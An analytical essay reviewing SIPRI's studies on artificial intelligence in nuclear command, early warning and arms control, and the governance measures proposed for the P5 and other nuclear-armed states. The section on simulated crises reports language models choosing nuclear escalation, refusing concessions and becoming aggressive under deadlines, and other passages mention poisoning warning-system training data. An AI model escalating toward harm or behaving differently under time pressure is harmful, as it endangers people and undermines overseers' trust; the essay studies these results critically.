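# SIPRI's proposals for governing AI in nuclear forces, and the part they give the P5

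## The SIPRI studies and the terms they use

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute in Sweden, founded in 1966, that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. It works from open sources and has no access to any state's classified plans. Since 2018 its researchers have twice studied how the risk of nuclear war changes when nuclear-armed states bring artificial intelligence (AI) into their forces.

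The first round produced three volumes of essays titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Vincent Boulanin (2019) edited volume I, on the Euro-Atlantic region, which appeared in May. Lora Saalman (2019) edited volume II, on East Asia, which appeared in October, and Petr Topychkanov (2020) edited volume III, on South Asia, which appeared the following April. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), came out in June. It compared the regions and made recommendations to governments. In the second round, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked what states could agree to do about the problem in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, published in October.

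### Nuclear terms

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members of the treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and diplomats call them the P5. The other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the treaty, so they have no seat at P5 meetings or at conferences of the treaty's members. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

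A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers help preserve this capability because they are hard to find.

Strategic stability has several definitions, and SIPRI's own changed between the volumes and the later reports. Su and colleagues define it as a condition in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). Boulanin had earlier borrowed a looser definition from the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, in which countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent. The earlier definition suits the subject because much of what the contributors feared also depends on what states believe. For example, a state that wrongly thinks its submarines have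 become easy to find may behave just as it would if they had.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. States define the term differently. According to Su and colleagues, in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, while the US definition includes infrastructure for everything from situational awareness to force management.

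Launch on warning is a posture of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the attacking warheads land. It keeps land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaves leaders only minutes to judge whether the warning is real. US officials tend to speak of "launch under attack", meaning a launch after several independent sensors have confirmed the attack. Su and colleagues find that name misleading, since the missiles would be launched before any attacking warhead had exploded.

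SIPRI's authors use "AI" as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that once required human cognition. In the first round, they concentrated on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, and on autonomy, meaning a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input. They also used "nuclear weapon systems" in the broadest sense, to include early-warning radars, surveillance and command networks as well as warheads and missiles. Most of the uses they discuss therefore do not involve a computer deciding to launch.

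### The first round

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the first round as a two-year project. SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm in May 2018, another in Beijing that September with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and a third in Colombo in February 2019 with the Pathfinder Foundation. A further workshop in New York brought together participants from the different regions, and there were other events in Geneva and Seoul. At the regional workshops, AI experts and specialists in nuclear strategy and arms control heard panels, then split into small groups to analyse how military AI might upset strategic stability and what might reduce the danger. The essays came out of these discussions.

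The organisers began with the hypothesis that the effect of military AI would differ from region to region. Boulanin and colleagues list the factors they expected to matter, including the size and sophistication of arsenals, the speed at which armed forces adopt technology, geography, and how settled relations between the rivals are. The hypothesis is sensible, but the design could hardly have refuted it, because each region had its own editor and authors, and some difference in emphasis would have appeared anyway.

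The contributors' nationalities also shaped the results. Participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. South Korean and Chinese authors therefore had to describe North Korea's programmes from outside. Of the eight contributors to the South Asian volume, two were Indian, one was Pakistani, and the other five came from Russia, Sri Lanka and the Netherlands.

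### What the regional volumes found

The fourteen Euro-Atlantic contributors worried most about haste. According to Boulanin, they broadly agreed that the machine-learning systems of the time were brittle, meaning that they did well at the narrow task they were trained for but could fail badly at a slightly different one. Designers could not fully explain the systems' behaviour, and an adversary could fool the systems with false inputs. Several contributors feared that a state might lower its safety standards despite these weaknesses to keep ahead of its rivals.

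According to the SIPRI studies, AI was unlikely to transform nuclear strategy soon. Nuclear forces had relied on automation for decades, those who run them adopt new technology slowly, and no AI system yet posed a credible threat to another state's second-strike capability. Boulanin concluded that recent advances would most likely worsen old risks rather than create new ones. If so, old remedies still apply, such as keeping fewer weapons on high alert.

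That conclusion slightly simplifies the essays it draws on. In the same volume, Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae describe attacks that machine learning itself makes possible, such as poisoning the data a system learns from. The description of AI as able to manage only extremely narrow tasks fit the AI of 2018, but current models are far more general. The complaint about opacity is less dated, and Su and colleagues were still making it in 2025.

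In the Euro-Atlantic volume, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argued that a state might take dangerous steps because it believed a rival's AI could defeat its retaliatory force, even if that belief was wrong. This mistake is easy to make because AI is software, which outsiders cannot count as they count missiles.

In East Asia the worry was nearly the opposite. Saalman found two themes in the Beijing workshop and the thirteen authors' essays: asymmetry between strong and weak states, and the difficulty of signalling intentions. Many contributors saw AI as an equaliser that would let a state with poor early warning and a small arsenal detect threats sooner and respond faster. They also feared that it would help the strongest state most. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, argued that the United States might use AI to work out the routes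 and launch sites of China's mobile missiles, whose survival depends on staying hidden. One Chinese participant warned that China's second strike could become a "third strike", in which China suffers successive attacks and never gets to retaliate. The participant said China would then have to take countermeasures in advance, despite its official promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Saalman uses the term "false negative" for the underlying fear, that a warning system will fail to detect a real attack. She suggests that states that feel at a disadvantage may accept the risks of machine learning to avoid the greater danger of a surprise attack. Early adoption could therefore seem prudent in Beijing even though it seemed hasty in Stockholm. I think this is the most useful disagreement in the project, because it implies that the states that feel most exposed will give the least weight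 to advice to wait until AI is reliable.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the Euro-Atlantic findings. It comes from expert comments and Chinese technical writing, and no official doctrine confirms it. Saalman had also published the false-negative argument before the workshop. Still, Li and the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin describe much the same fear of a disarming strike.

The East Asian authors also broadened the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted strategic stability to cover conventional forces as well as technical, behavioural and institutional factors. One workshop participant went further, saying that every state in the region could count as the equivalent of a nuclear power because of its effect on the others. This argument is somewhat persuasive for Japan and South Korea, which rely on US nuclear protection and whose experts offered some of the most detailed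 ideas on arms control. It also makes the concept much harder to apply, since almost any military change would then affect strategic stability.

South Asia had less military AI to discuss. Topychkanov describes India's advances as modest and Pakistan's as even less visible. India's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics had worked on strategic military applications for at least two decades, yet neither Indian contributor could name a product of the centre with a direct link to nuclear forces. One of them, Kritika Roy, attributed this to caution about unreliable systems and to slow, risk-averse procurement. For Pakistan, only indirect indicators were available. Topychkanov recalls that India had already warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva about the automation of nuclear command more than thirty years earlier, at about the time SIPRI published its first book on arms and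 AI (1987).

India and Pakistan are neighbours, and a crisis leaves them a few minutes to assess a threat, decide and act. They had such a crisis in February 2019, the month of the Colombo workshop, and both sides flew aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. In South Asia, a false alarm could be mistaken for a real one because there is less time to check it than Washington or Moscow might have. Even so, the contributors did not think that AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future. Some wanted a binding international agreement to limit military AI, while others thought it more feasible to begin with transparency and a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrine.

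Indian scholars object to studying nuclear issues by region. The category "South Asia" fits Pakistan, whose nuclear doctrine centres on India, but India also has to deter China. A study organised by region will therefore put some nuclear rivals in different regions.

Boulanin and colleagues tried to derive a general rule from the regional differences. They argue that AI is likely to be destabilising where it widens a gap between rivals, but might even help where rivals are already evenly matched, by giving leaders more confidence that they can manage a crisis. The rule explains the East Asian fears well. It fits the Euro-Atlantic region less well than one might expect, because the United States and Russia are unequal in conventional technology, and Boulanin had identified a Russian nuclear build-up to offset that inequality as a likely danger.

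The final report covers eight states and leaves out Israel, which has not declared its arsenal. According to the report, armed forces would probably adopt AI in nuclear systems slowly, and it is hard to imagine AI triggering nuclear use without political tension and poor communication. The report acknowledges that much of this is informed speculation, since governments had published very little on the subject.

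### The second round

The German Federal Foreign Office funded the research, workshops and publications behind the October 2025 report. Carnegie also continued its funding, paying for *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025).

Fei Su, Wilfred Wan, Lora Saalman and Vladislav Chernavskikh wrote the October report. Su and Saalman had also co-written the 2020 report, and Boulanin commented on drafts of the new one. Where the two reports agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on both.

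Su and colleagues read official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing from the main states, some of it in Chinese and Russian, and arranged the results by type of risk, whereas the earlier method was to commission essays region by region. They cover all nine nuclear-armed states and include the views of states without nuclear weapons. They wanted to find out how far governments share an understanding of the dangers and of what it means to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

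Claims about what nuclear-armed states in general believe are much better supported for the United States, the United Kingdom and France, whose governments publish their positions, than for Russia or India. The study acknowledges that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. For India, it relies on retired officers and academics. For Russia, it uses Western institutes' studies of Russian experts and a newspaper interview with the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces.

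### What "pragmatic" means

Both reports call for pragmatism, but neither defines it. In the 2020 report, the word mostly refers to the feasibility of measures and the order in which to take them. Boulanin and colleagues observed that the conditions for arms control talks had worsened dramatically while the discussion of AI had barely begun, and they wanted governments to choose measures that could work under those conditions. They called a step-by-step approach the most pragmatic, with states raising awareness, increasing transparency, cooperating on shared problems, and agreeing on concrete limits, either in sequence or in parallel. Workshop participants generally thought a new arms control treaty would be premature.

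By 2025, SIPRI's use of the word was closer to the states' own language. Su and colleagues first apply it to establishing what each country means by "human control" and which systems it has in mind, since governments endorse the phrase without agreeing on what it means. They later apply it to using existing forums, inviting states to submit their views, and working jointly on AI that reduces nuclear risk. These uses all reflect a preference for what mistrustful governments might do now over what an ideal treaty would contain.

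They use "pragmatic" most loosely when they apply it to addressing autonomous nuclear weapon systems before anyone fields them, and offer an international ban as an example of a near-term, easily achievable goal. There is a good case for acting early, because no state would have to give up a weapon it already has. But they add that the ban might need to cover every platform able to carry either conventional or nuclear arms, to stop states from relabelling their systems. That could include many of the drones and underwater vehicles that armed forces most want, so a ban that broad would be hard to achieve.

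## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Su and colleagues describe three routes by which AI could make nuclear war more likely. First, AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could mislead the people who decide on nuclear use. Second, if AI helps a rival find a state's submarines and mobile missiles, or only seems to, that state could fear for its second-strike forces and take risky precautions. Third, AI could improve conventional weapons, drones and cyber tools that can reach nuclear forces or their warning systems. Wartime cases support the third route, but the first two rest mostly on reasoning about systems that states keep secret.

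### AI inside nuclear command

AI could be used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to sift radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, guide weapons and adjust their targets, or summarise information for leaders and suggest what to do. Its appeal is that a leader who learns of a launch sooner has longer to think. Boulanin and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the same technology speeds up the fighting, which takes away the time gained and strengthens the case for automating more.

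A warning system can report an attack that is not happening, as a Soviet one did in 1983, or miss a real one. With a given set of sensors, designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so the fear of false negatives that Saalman described is also a reason to tolerate false alarms.

The opacity of machine learning makes both errors harder to catch, especially in a few minutes. Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, argues that this opacity would leave decision makers doubting the system in an emergency. It would also help an attacker who had poisoned the training data, because operators who cannot see how the system reaches its results might not notice that the results are skewed.

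A Russian expert at SIPRI's workshops said that false alarms like the one in 1983 "actually happen all the time", so states with weapons on alert do not launch on a warning from a single system. They check the warning against other systems, and could do the same with AI systems trained on different data. This is reassuring about the United States and Russia, but less so about a state that cannot afford several independent systems, and other participants repeatedly brought up North Korea. Cross-checking also helps less if all the systems were trained on similar simulations and share blind spots.

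AI systems might well have to learn from simulations, since no state has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945. Wargames can supply only their designers' assumptions, including national prejudices about how the enemy behaves. How much this matters depends on the task. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, from guesses about what an adversary intends. States test missiles often, so software can learn to recognise a launch from real examples, but it has almost none to learn from when predicting whether a rival is about to start a nuclear war.

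According to Su and colleagues, this shortage makes it necessary to rely on large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots. That step in the argument is weak, because language models have learned from accounts of the same few crises and no government has to use one. But armed forces have tested such models for planning, so it is worth knowing how they behave in a crisis.

### Language models in simulated crises

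Su and colleagues say multiple studies and wargames have found that language models can contribute to escalation, but they cite only one. In that experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

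No model de-escalated significantly over the course of the game in any scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in up to 0.21% of its actions, which is slightly more than one nuclear action per run because each run contained hundreds of actions. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used them in about 7% of its actions. It once justified a nuclear strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

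Those models are long out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

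In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

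The most worrying result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one. Anyone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne admits that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

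The game's rules explain much of the 95% figure, and a person trying to win under them might also have used nuclear weapons. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Both sides could see the results of earlier turns, so a model could learn that restraint lost territory. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory and not on how many people survived.

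Neither experiment had human players, so neither shows whether language models escalate more than people do. Chernavskikh and Palayer mistakenly cite Rivera and colleagues for the finding that language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants. Rivera and colleagues only remark, based on earlier wargames, that people tend to be more cautious. Chernavskikh and Palayer may have had in mind another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues. According to Payne, that study compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

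These games provide very little evidence about how likely a real NC3 system is to cause a nuclear war. The models had no raw sensor data to interpret and no officers who could refuse an order, and as Payne notes, no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Twenty-one games are also too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three. The games are better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on how the problem is framed. That matters even for a system that only gives advice, because its advice could become more aggressive as a deadline approaches, when a leader has the least time to question it.

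### Fear for the retaliatory force

The second route begins when one state's AI works well, or when a rival thinks it does, even if the AI makes no mistakes.

A large fleet of cheap drones, on and under the water, could in theory find, follow and perhaps attack missile submarines. According to Boulanin and colleagues, naval warfare experts regard this idea with "extreme scepticism". Seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need, and placing enough drones where they would be useful is difficult. Drones could more easily watch the straits that a submarine has to cross to reach the open ocean. This is a greater problem for China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few missile submarines, than for the United States or Russia.

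On land, the worry is the one Li Xiang raised about mobile missiles. A 2018 paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing reported that this worry was growing in both Russia and China. The fear also exists in the United States, which causes most of it. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines, and argued for road-mobile missiles as a backup.

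A frightened state could adopt AI hastily, build more nuclear weapons, drop a promise not to use them first, put them on higher alert, or automate retaliation. Participants in SIPRI's workshops thought insecurity about AI alone was unlikely to make a state raise its alert level, and they doubted that any major nuclear power would let a machine decide whether to launch. But no agreement forbids this, and states have a reason to try it. Payne cites a 2025 study by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz in which automated systems seemed to make nuclear threats more credible because they reduced human control.

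Su and colleagues are most concerned about launch on warning, and they cite several signs that it is spreading. US officials point to China's new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. India now keeps some Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews fit the warheads in advance, and has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range warning radars. But Su and colleagues concede that AI has not been directly associated with these efforts. The shift may well be real, but it would probably be happening without AI, because missile defences and accurate conventional missiles already give smaller nuclear powers reason to worry.

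Chernavskikh and Palayer, citing a 2025 article by the political scientist Charles Glaser, expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain able to survive an attack in the near term. Even after finding those forces, an attacker would still need enough weapons to destroy submarines, silo fields and several airbases. They are less confident about smaller and less varied forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan.

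Boulanin and colleagues point out that AI could also help a weaker state. By using AI to improve its own nuclear forces, with better warning, stronger protection against cyberattacks or delivery systems that are harder to destroy, it might restore a balance in which neither side could attack safely. The argument is sound, but it depends on whether the weaker state can build such systems and make them reliable. Pakistan has so far taken a more familiar path, working on missiles that carry several warheads each, partly in response to Indian missile defences that reportedly use AI. That may restore Pakistan's confidence, but it also gives India a reason to build more.

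### Conventional weapons that reach nuclear forces

Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. The US satellites that warn of nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either type of warhead. An attack on such a system may therefore look like the start of an attempt to disarm its owner, even if the attacker's aims were only conventional. AI adds to this danger by making drones, missiles and cyberattacks more effective, including those of states without nuclear weapons.

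Ukraine is one such state. In 2024 and 2025, its AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the air attacks that could lead to nuclear use. The Ukrainian attacks are the best evidence for any of the three routes, because they actually happened and hit the kind of target that SIPRI worries about. They are also evidence of restraint, because Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

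The case from South Asia is less clear. During the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan. One strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30–45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues link the episode to AI by stating that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition.

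Their only source for that statement is a blog post from the Center for International Strategic Studies, a Pakistani think tank. They cite no Indian official, manufacturer or technical analysis. The 30–45 second figure comes from the adviser's remarks, as reported by the *Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper. It is plausible for a fast missile that radar detects late, but the adviser had an interest in stressing how reckless the strike was. The AI guidance is best treated as unconfirmed.

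Whether the missile carried AI may not matter much. Without AI, it would have flown at the same speed over the same distance, and Pakistan would have been just as unsure about its warhead. The short warning did not force anyone to launch either, because a government that expects its nuclear forces to survive can wait to see what explodes. Seconds become critical if leaders fear losing the ability to respond, which is why striking near the command centres was so risky. Su and colleagues also argue that the experience gives Pakistan an incentive to speed up its reactions with AI. This link between AI and nuclear risk is more convincing, but it is a prediction, and they offer no evidence that Pakistan has acted on the incentive.

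Boulanin and colleagues describe a hypothetical crisis, imagined by a workshop participant, in which AI has a clearer role. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object, which might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States notices and does the same. The object is a surveillance drone that a non-nuclear US ally has lost control of. The ally has not told Washington, so the United States cannot explain the object.

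Autonomy matters in this scenario because the drone can keep travelling after its owner has lost contact, and it has no crew to surface and identify themselves. The scenario also depends on poor communication and on two arsenals already on alert. It stops well short of nuclear use, and Boulanin and colleagues call it a remote possibility. A real incident suggests that drones can make a confrontation easier to settle. In December 2016, China seized a US underwater drone and returned it about a week later without serious damage to relations, whereas seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more dangerous.

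### How much of the risk comes from AI

The workshops also considered whether AI could lead a state to start a nuclear war on purpose. In one scenario, software predicts that an enemy is preparing to attack, and the government strikes first. Participants found this hard to believe, because leaders would want confirmation from other sources, including human ones, and might wait until sensors detected a launch. They found it more plausible that a state would turn to nuclear weapons if it faced defeat in a conventional war, partly because its enemy had better AI. In that scenario, AI is only one of many causes of the defeat, and the two states must already be at war or close to it.

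This is why Boulanin and colleagues doubted that AI alone would trigger nuclear use. But AI could still be an important cause in combination with others, and crises between nuclear-armed states do occur. SIPRI's studies lack a way to estimate how much more dangerous AI would make such a crisis.

Drawing on work by the political scientist Benjamin Zala, Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI is more likely to undermine the conditions people need to exercise judgement than to remove them from decisions. If software has already selected and interpreted the intelligence and ranked the options, a leader may be free to choose but have little independent basis for choosing. This could happen without any malfunction, and investigators might struggle to identify it afterwards.

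The danger of an AI error depends heavily on arrangements that don't involve AI. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a mistaken assessment could have consequences before anyone corrected it. China and India have typically stored warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, leaving more time to discover an error. Some states let one leader order a nuclear strike, while others may require a group to agree. The Indian canisters and China's apparent interest in faster launch are therefore worrying even if neither involves AI, because they leave people less time to catch a machine's mistake.

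## Human control and the measures SIPRI proposes

Governments have so far responded to these dangers mostly by promising human control. In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Other governments have since endorsed the same wording. In much of what it proposes, SIPRI tries to work out what this wording should mean in practice.

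### What the promise covers

"Executing" a decision presumably means transmitting and carrying out a launch order. "Informing" one is much wider, and could include interpreting early-warning data, choosing targets and briefing the leader. But governments have not agreed on what makes an action "critical", so a state could automate any of these steps and still claim to keep the promise. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi used a narrower wording that covered only human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so a state could comply with it while automating everything before the decision.

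Su and colleagues suggest looking at how each state reaches a decision, since some have published parts of the process. US Strategic Command and other military commands nominate, vet and select targets. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, but an executive council supplies its information. Russia's doctrine refers to receiving data on ballistic missile launches. If software produces those data, it affects the decision even though a person gives the order.

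"Human in the loop" usually means that a machine cannot act until a person approves, and "human on the loop" that it acts unless a person intervenes. Governments that endorse human control may mean either. States have discussed the same question for lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, and a 2024 UN report on those talks lists more specific requirements: operators must be able to exercise judgement, restrict the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and switch the system off. Some of these could apply to nuclear forces, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so any intervention would have to come earlier.

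Having a human in the loop can guarantee little, as the Soviet system Perimetr shows. The Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, in 1985 to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. As Boulanin and colleagues describe it, someone first had to switch the system on. It then checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether the link to the General Staff had been lost. If both had happened, the authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Perimetr arguably had a human in the loop because that person made the final decision, but they might have known little beyond what the system reported.

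### Two objections

Some officials of states without nuclear weapons fear that stressing human control may legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States included a promise of human control in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but had removed it by November. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, attributes the removal to this concern, citing unnamed US officials. A later international text included the promise but added that it did not affect the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

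That proviso answers much of the objection, because a rule about who may decide does not make the decision right. The officials still have a point that the promise requires little of the states that make it. According to SIPRI's March 2025 paper *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the promise fits a pattern of risk-reduction measures that do not require nuclear-armed states to fundamentally change their behaviour, capabilities or strategies.

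The other, more serious objection is that such commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and governance frameworks accompany them, as Saltini and a co-author write in a 2024 article that Su and colleagues quote. Automation bias is a good reason to agree, because if officers routinely accept a system's output, a state can keep a person at every step and gain almost no protection.

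Boulanin and colleagues add that people can trust a machine too little, citing the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In other cases, operators who have been watching an automated system cannot grasp the situation quickly enough when they suddenly have to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues blame this problem for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which US Patriot air-defence missiles killed people on their own side. The remedies can conflict, since telling officers to be more sceptical of a warning system makes them more likely to dismiss a correct warning.

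### The safeguards of 2020

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko reported five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, had minutes to assess the report. He and his team checked other intelligence but could neither confirm nor rule out an attack. Petrov reported a false alarm because he knew the system's technical limits and reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

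Boulanin and colleagues conclude that early-warning systems should stay separate from the systems that command a launch, with humans as the only link between them. They would also give humans the final say in interpreting a warning and allow only humans to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

However, Petrov's reasoning worked because the alarm was odd, and a false report of hundreds of missiles would have been harder to dismiss. In November 1979, US computers displayed a massive Soviet strike after a training simulation somehow entered the live warning display. Officers discovered the mistake by examining the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. This incident supports another of the 2020 safeguards, never launching on the basis of a single source, better than Petrov's does. Boulanin and colleagues would require the Russian expert's cross-checking, with different sensors,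 algorithms and training data, and have skilled analysts check the results.

Boulanin and colleagues conclude from the Patriot incidents that human supervision is not enough by itself. Armed forces should test each system to find its limits, design displays that let operators understand what is happening, and run trials to measure how well operators follow events. Operators often need more training as automation increases, because they have to recognise when an unfamiliar and usually reliable system is wrong. Armed forces should also spread control across the chain of command, so that one person's mistake is less likely to decide the outcome.

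The most restrictive recommendation is to keep machine learning out of the most critical parts of the nuclear forces, above all command and control, until engineers have reliable ways to test it. Boulanin and colleagues would allow it in early warning, with enough cross-checking. That distinction is sensible because a warning can be checked before an irreversible launch, but it depends heavily on the quality of the cross-checks.

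### How much a second algorithm helps

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that are not from SIPRI, shows what cross-checking can achieve. Suppose a warning system records 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, producing an average of one false alarm a year. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system always detects one. Over 1,000 years, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and one correct alarm.

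If a system adds a second, equally accurate algorithm and counts an alarm only when both indicate an attack, the result depends on how often the two algorithms make the same mistakes.

| Warning system | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm | 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two algorithms with independent errors | 0.0001 | about 10 in 11 |
| Second algorithm repeats 1% of the first one's errors | about 0.01 | about 1 in 11 |
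| Second algorithm repeats half of the first one's errors | about 0.5 | about 1 in 500 |

The improvement is very large if the algorithms' errors are independent. But even a 1% overlap removes most of it, and training on similar simulations could easily cause more overlap than that. Using different training data is therefore only a start, and engineers would also have to measure how often the algorithms fail together, which is difficult when failures are rare.

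The same reasoning applies to people. If an officer always believes the machine, the officer repeats all of its errors, and the share of alarms that are real stays at 1 in 1,000. Petrov was useful because he had grounds for doubt that did not come from Oko.

Requiring two alarms also makes missing a real attack more likely, which the example leaves out by assuming perfect detection. If each algorithm independently caught 95% of real attacks, both would detect the same attack only about 90% of the time. A government that mainly fears missing an attack might therefore reject the safeguard.

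### Reassuring other states

Boulanin and colleagues' four closing recommendations mainly concern relations between states, because better domestic safeguards do little to reassure a rival that cannot see them.

To raise awareness, SIPRI proposes three kinds of talks. Academics and other experts would meet informally ("track 2") to agree on vocabulary and discuss general problems without touching on secrets. Meetings that also include officials ("track 1.5") would turn the results into policy ideas, and governments would then negotiate ("track 1"). It says companies should take part in the wider discussion because they develop much of the technology.

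For transparency, states would publish their policies on military AI and name an official other governments can contact about it. They would also explain how AI fits into their plans for nuclear forces and how people control its use in early warning. They could announce exercises, tests and peaceful seabed exploration that a rival might otherwise mistake for a threat.

The proposed cooperation between states includes joint research on testing AI. States might also develop a way for underwater systems to identify themselves as friend or foe, although Boulanin and colleagues consider this less likely. Such identification would be valuable in a crisis like the one imagined near Murmansk.

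The last recommendation is that states agree on limits. The clearest would be a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control, which would leave states free to use AI elsewhere. States could also restrict where and how long autonomous surveillance craft operate, or promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems.

Boulanin and colleagues also favour two older measures that have little to do with AI. They say a universal no-first-use pledge would be one of the most effective ways to prevent the escalation they describe, though some Russian and US workshop participants disagreed. They would also like Russia and the United States to take nuclear weapons off high alert, but they consider both steps unrealistic under current political conditions.

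### What the 2025 report adds

Su and colleagues would first ask nuclear-armed states to name the specific attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising, and then to work out how those attributes could cause trouble in each part of nuclear command. This is more useful than another general discussion of AI, because the answer may differ between a system that predicts an enemy's intentions and one that schedules maintenance.

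At the national level, SIPRI proposes that any fail-safe review, a check of the safeguards in a state's nuclear forces, should cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. The United States conducted such a review in 2022. SIPRI also proposes testing and security standards for the whole life of a weapon, with stricter requirements for riskier uses, as in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It further suggests a shutdown mechanism for dangerous systems. This could stop an autonomous weapon, but it is less attractive for a warning system, because switching one off in a crisis could leave leaders frightened and unable to tell whether they are under attack.

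The proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems would need to define them carefully, as well as cover dual-capable platforms broadly, as Su and colleagues suggest. They believe no autonomous nuclear weapon system is in operation yet, but they cite Russia's reported development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. A person could order Poseidon's launch, and the drone could then find its own way to the target. A ban that covers only autonomous launch decisions might allow Poseidon, while one that covers autonomous navigation would require Russia to abandon a major project.

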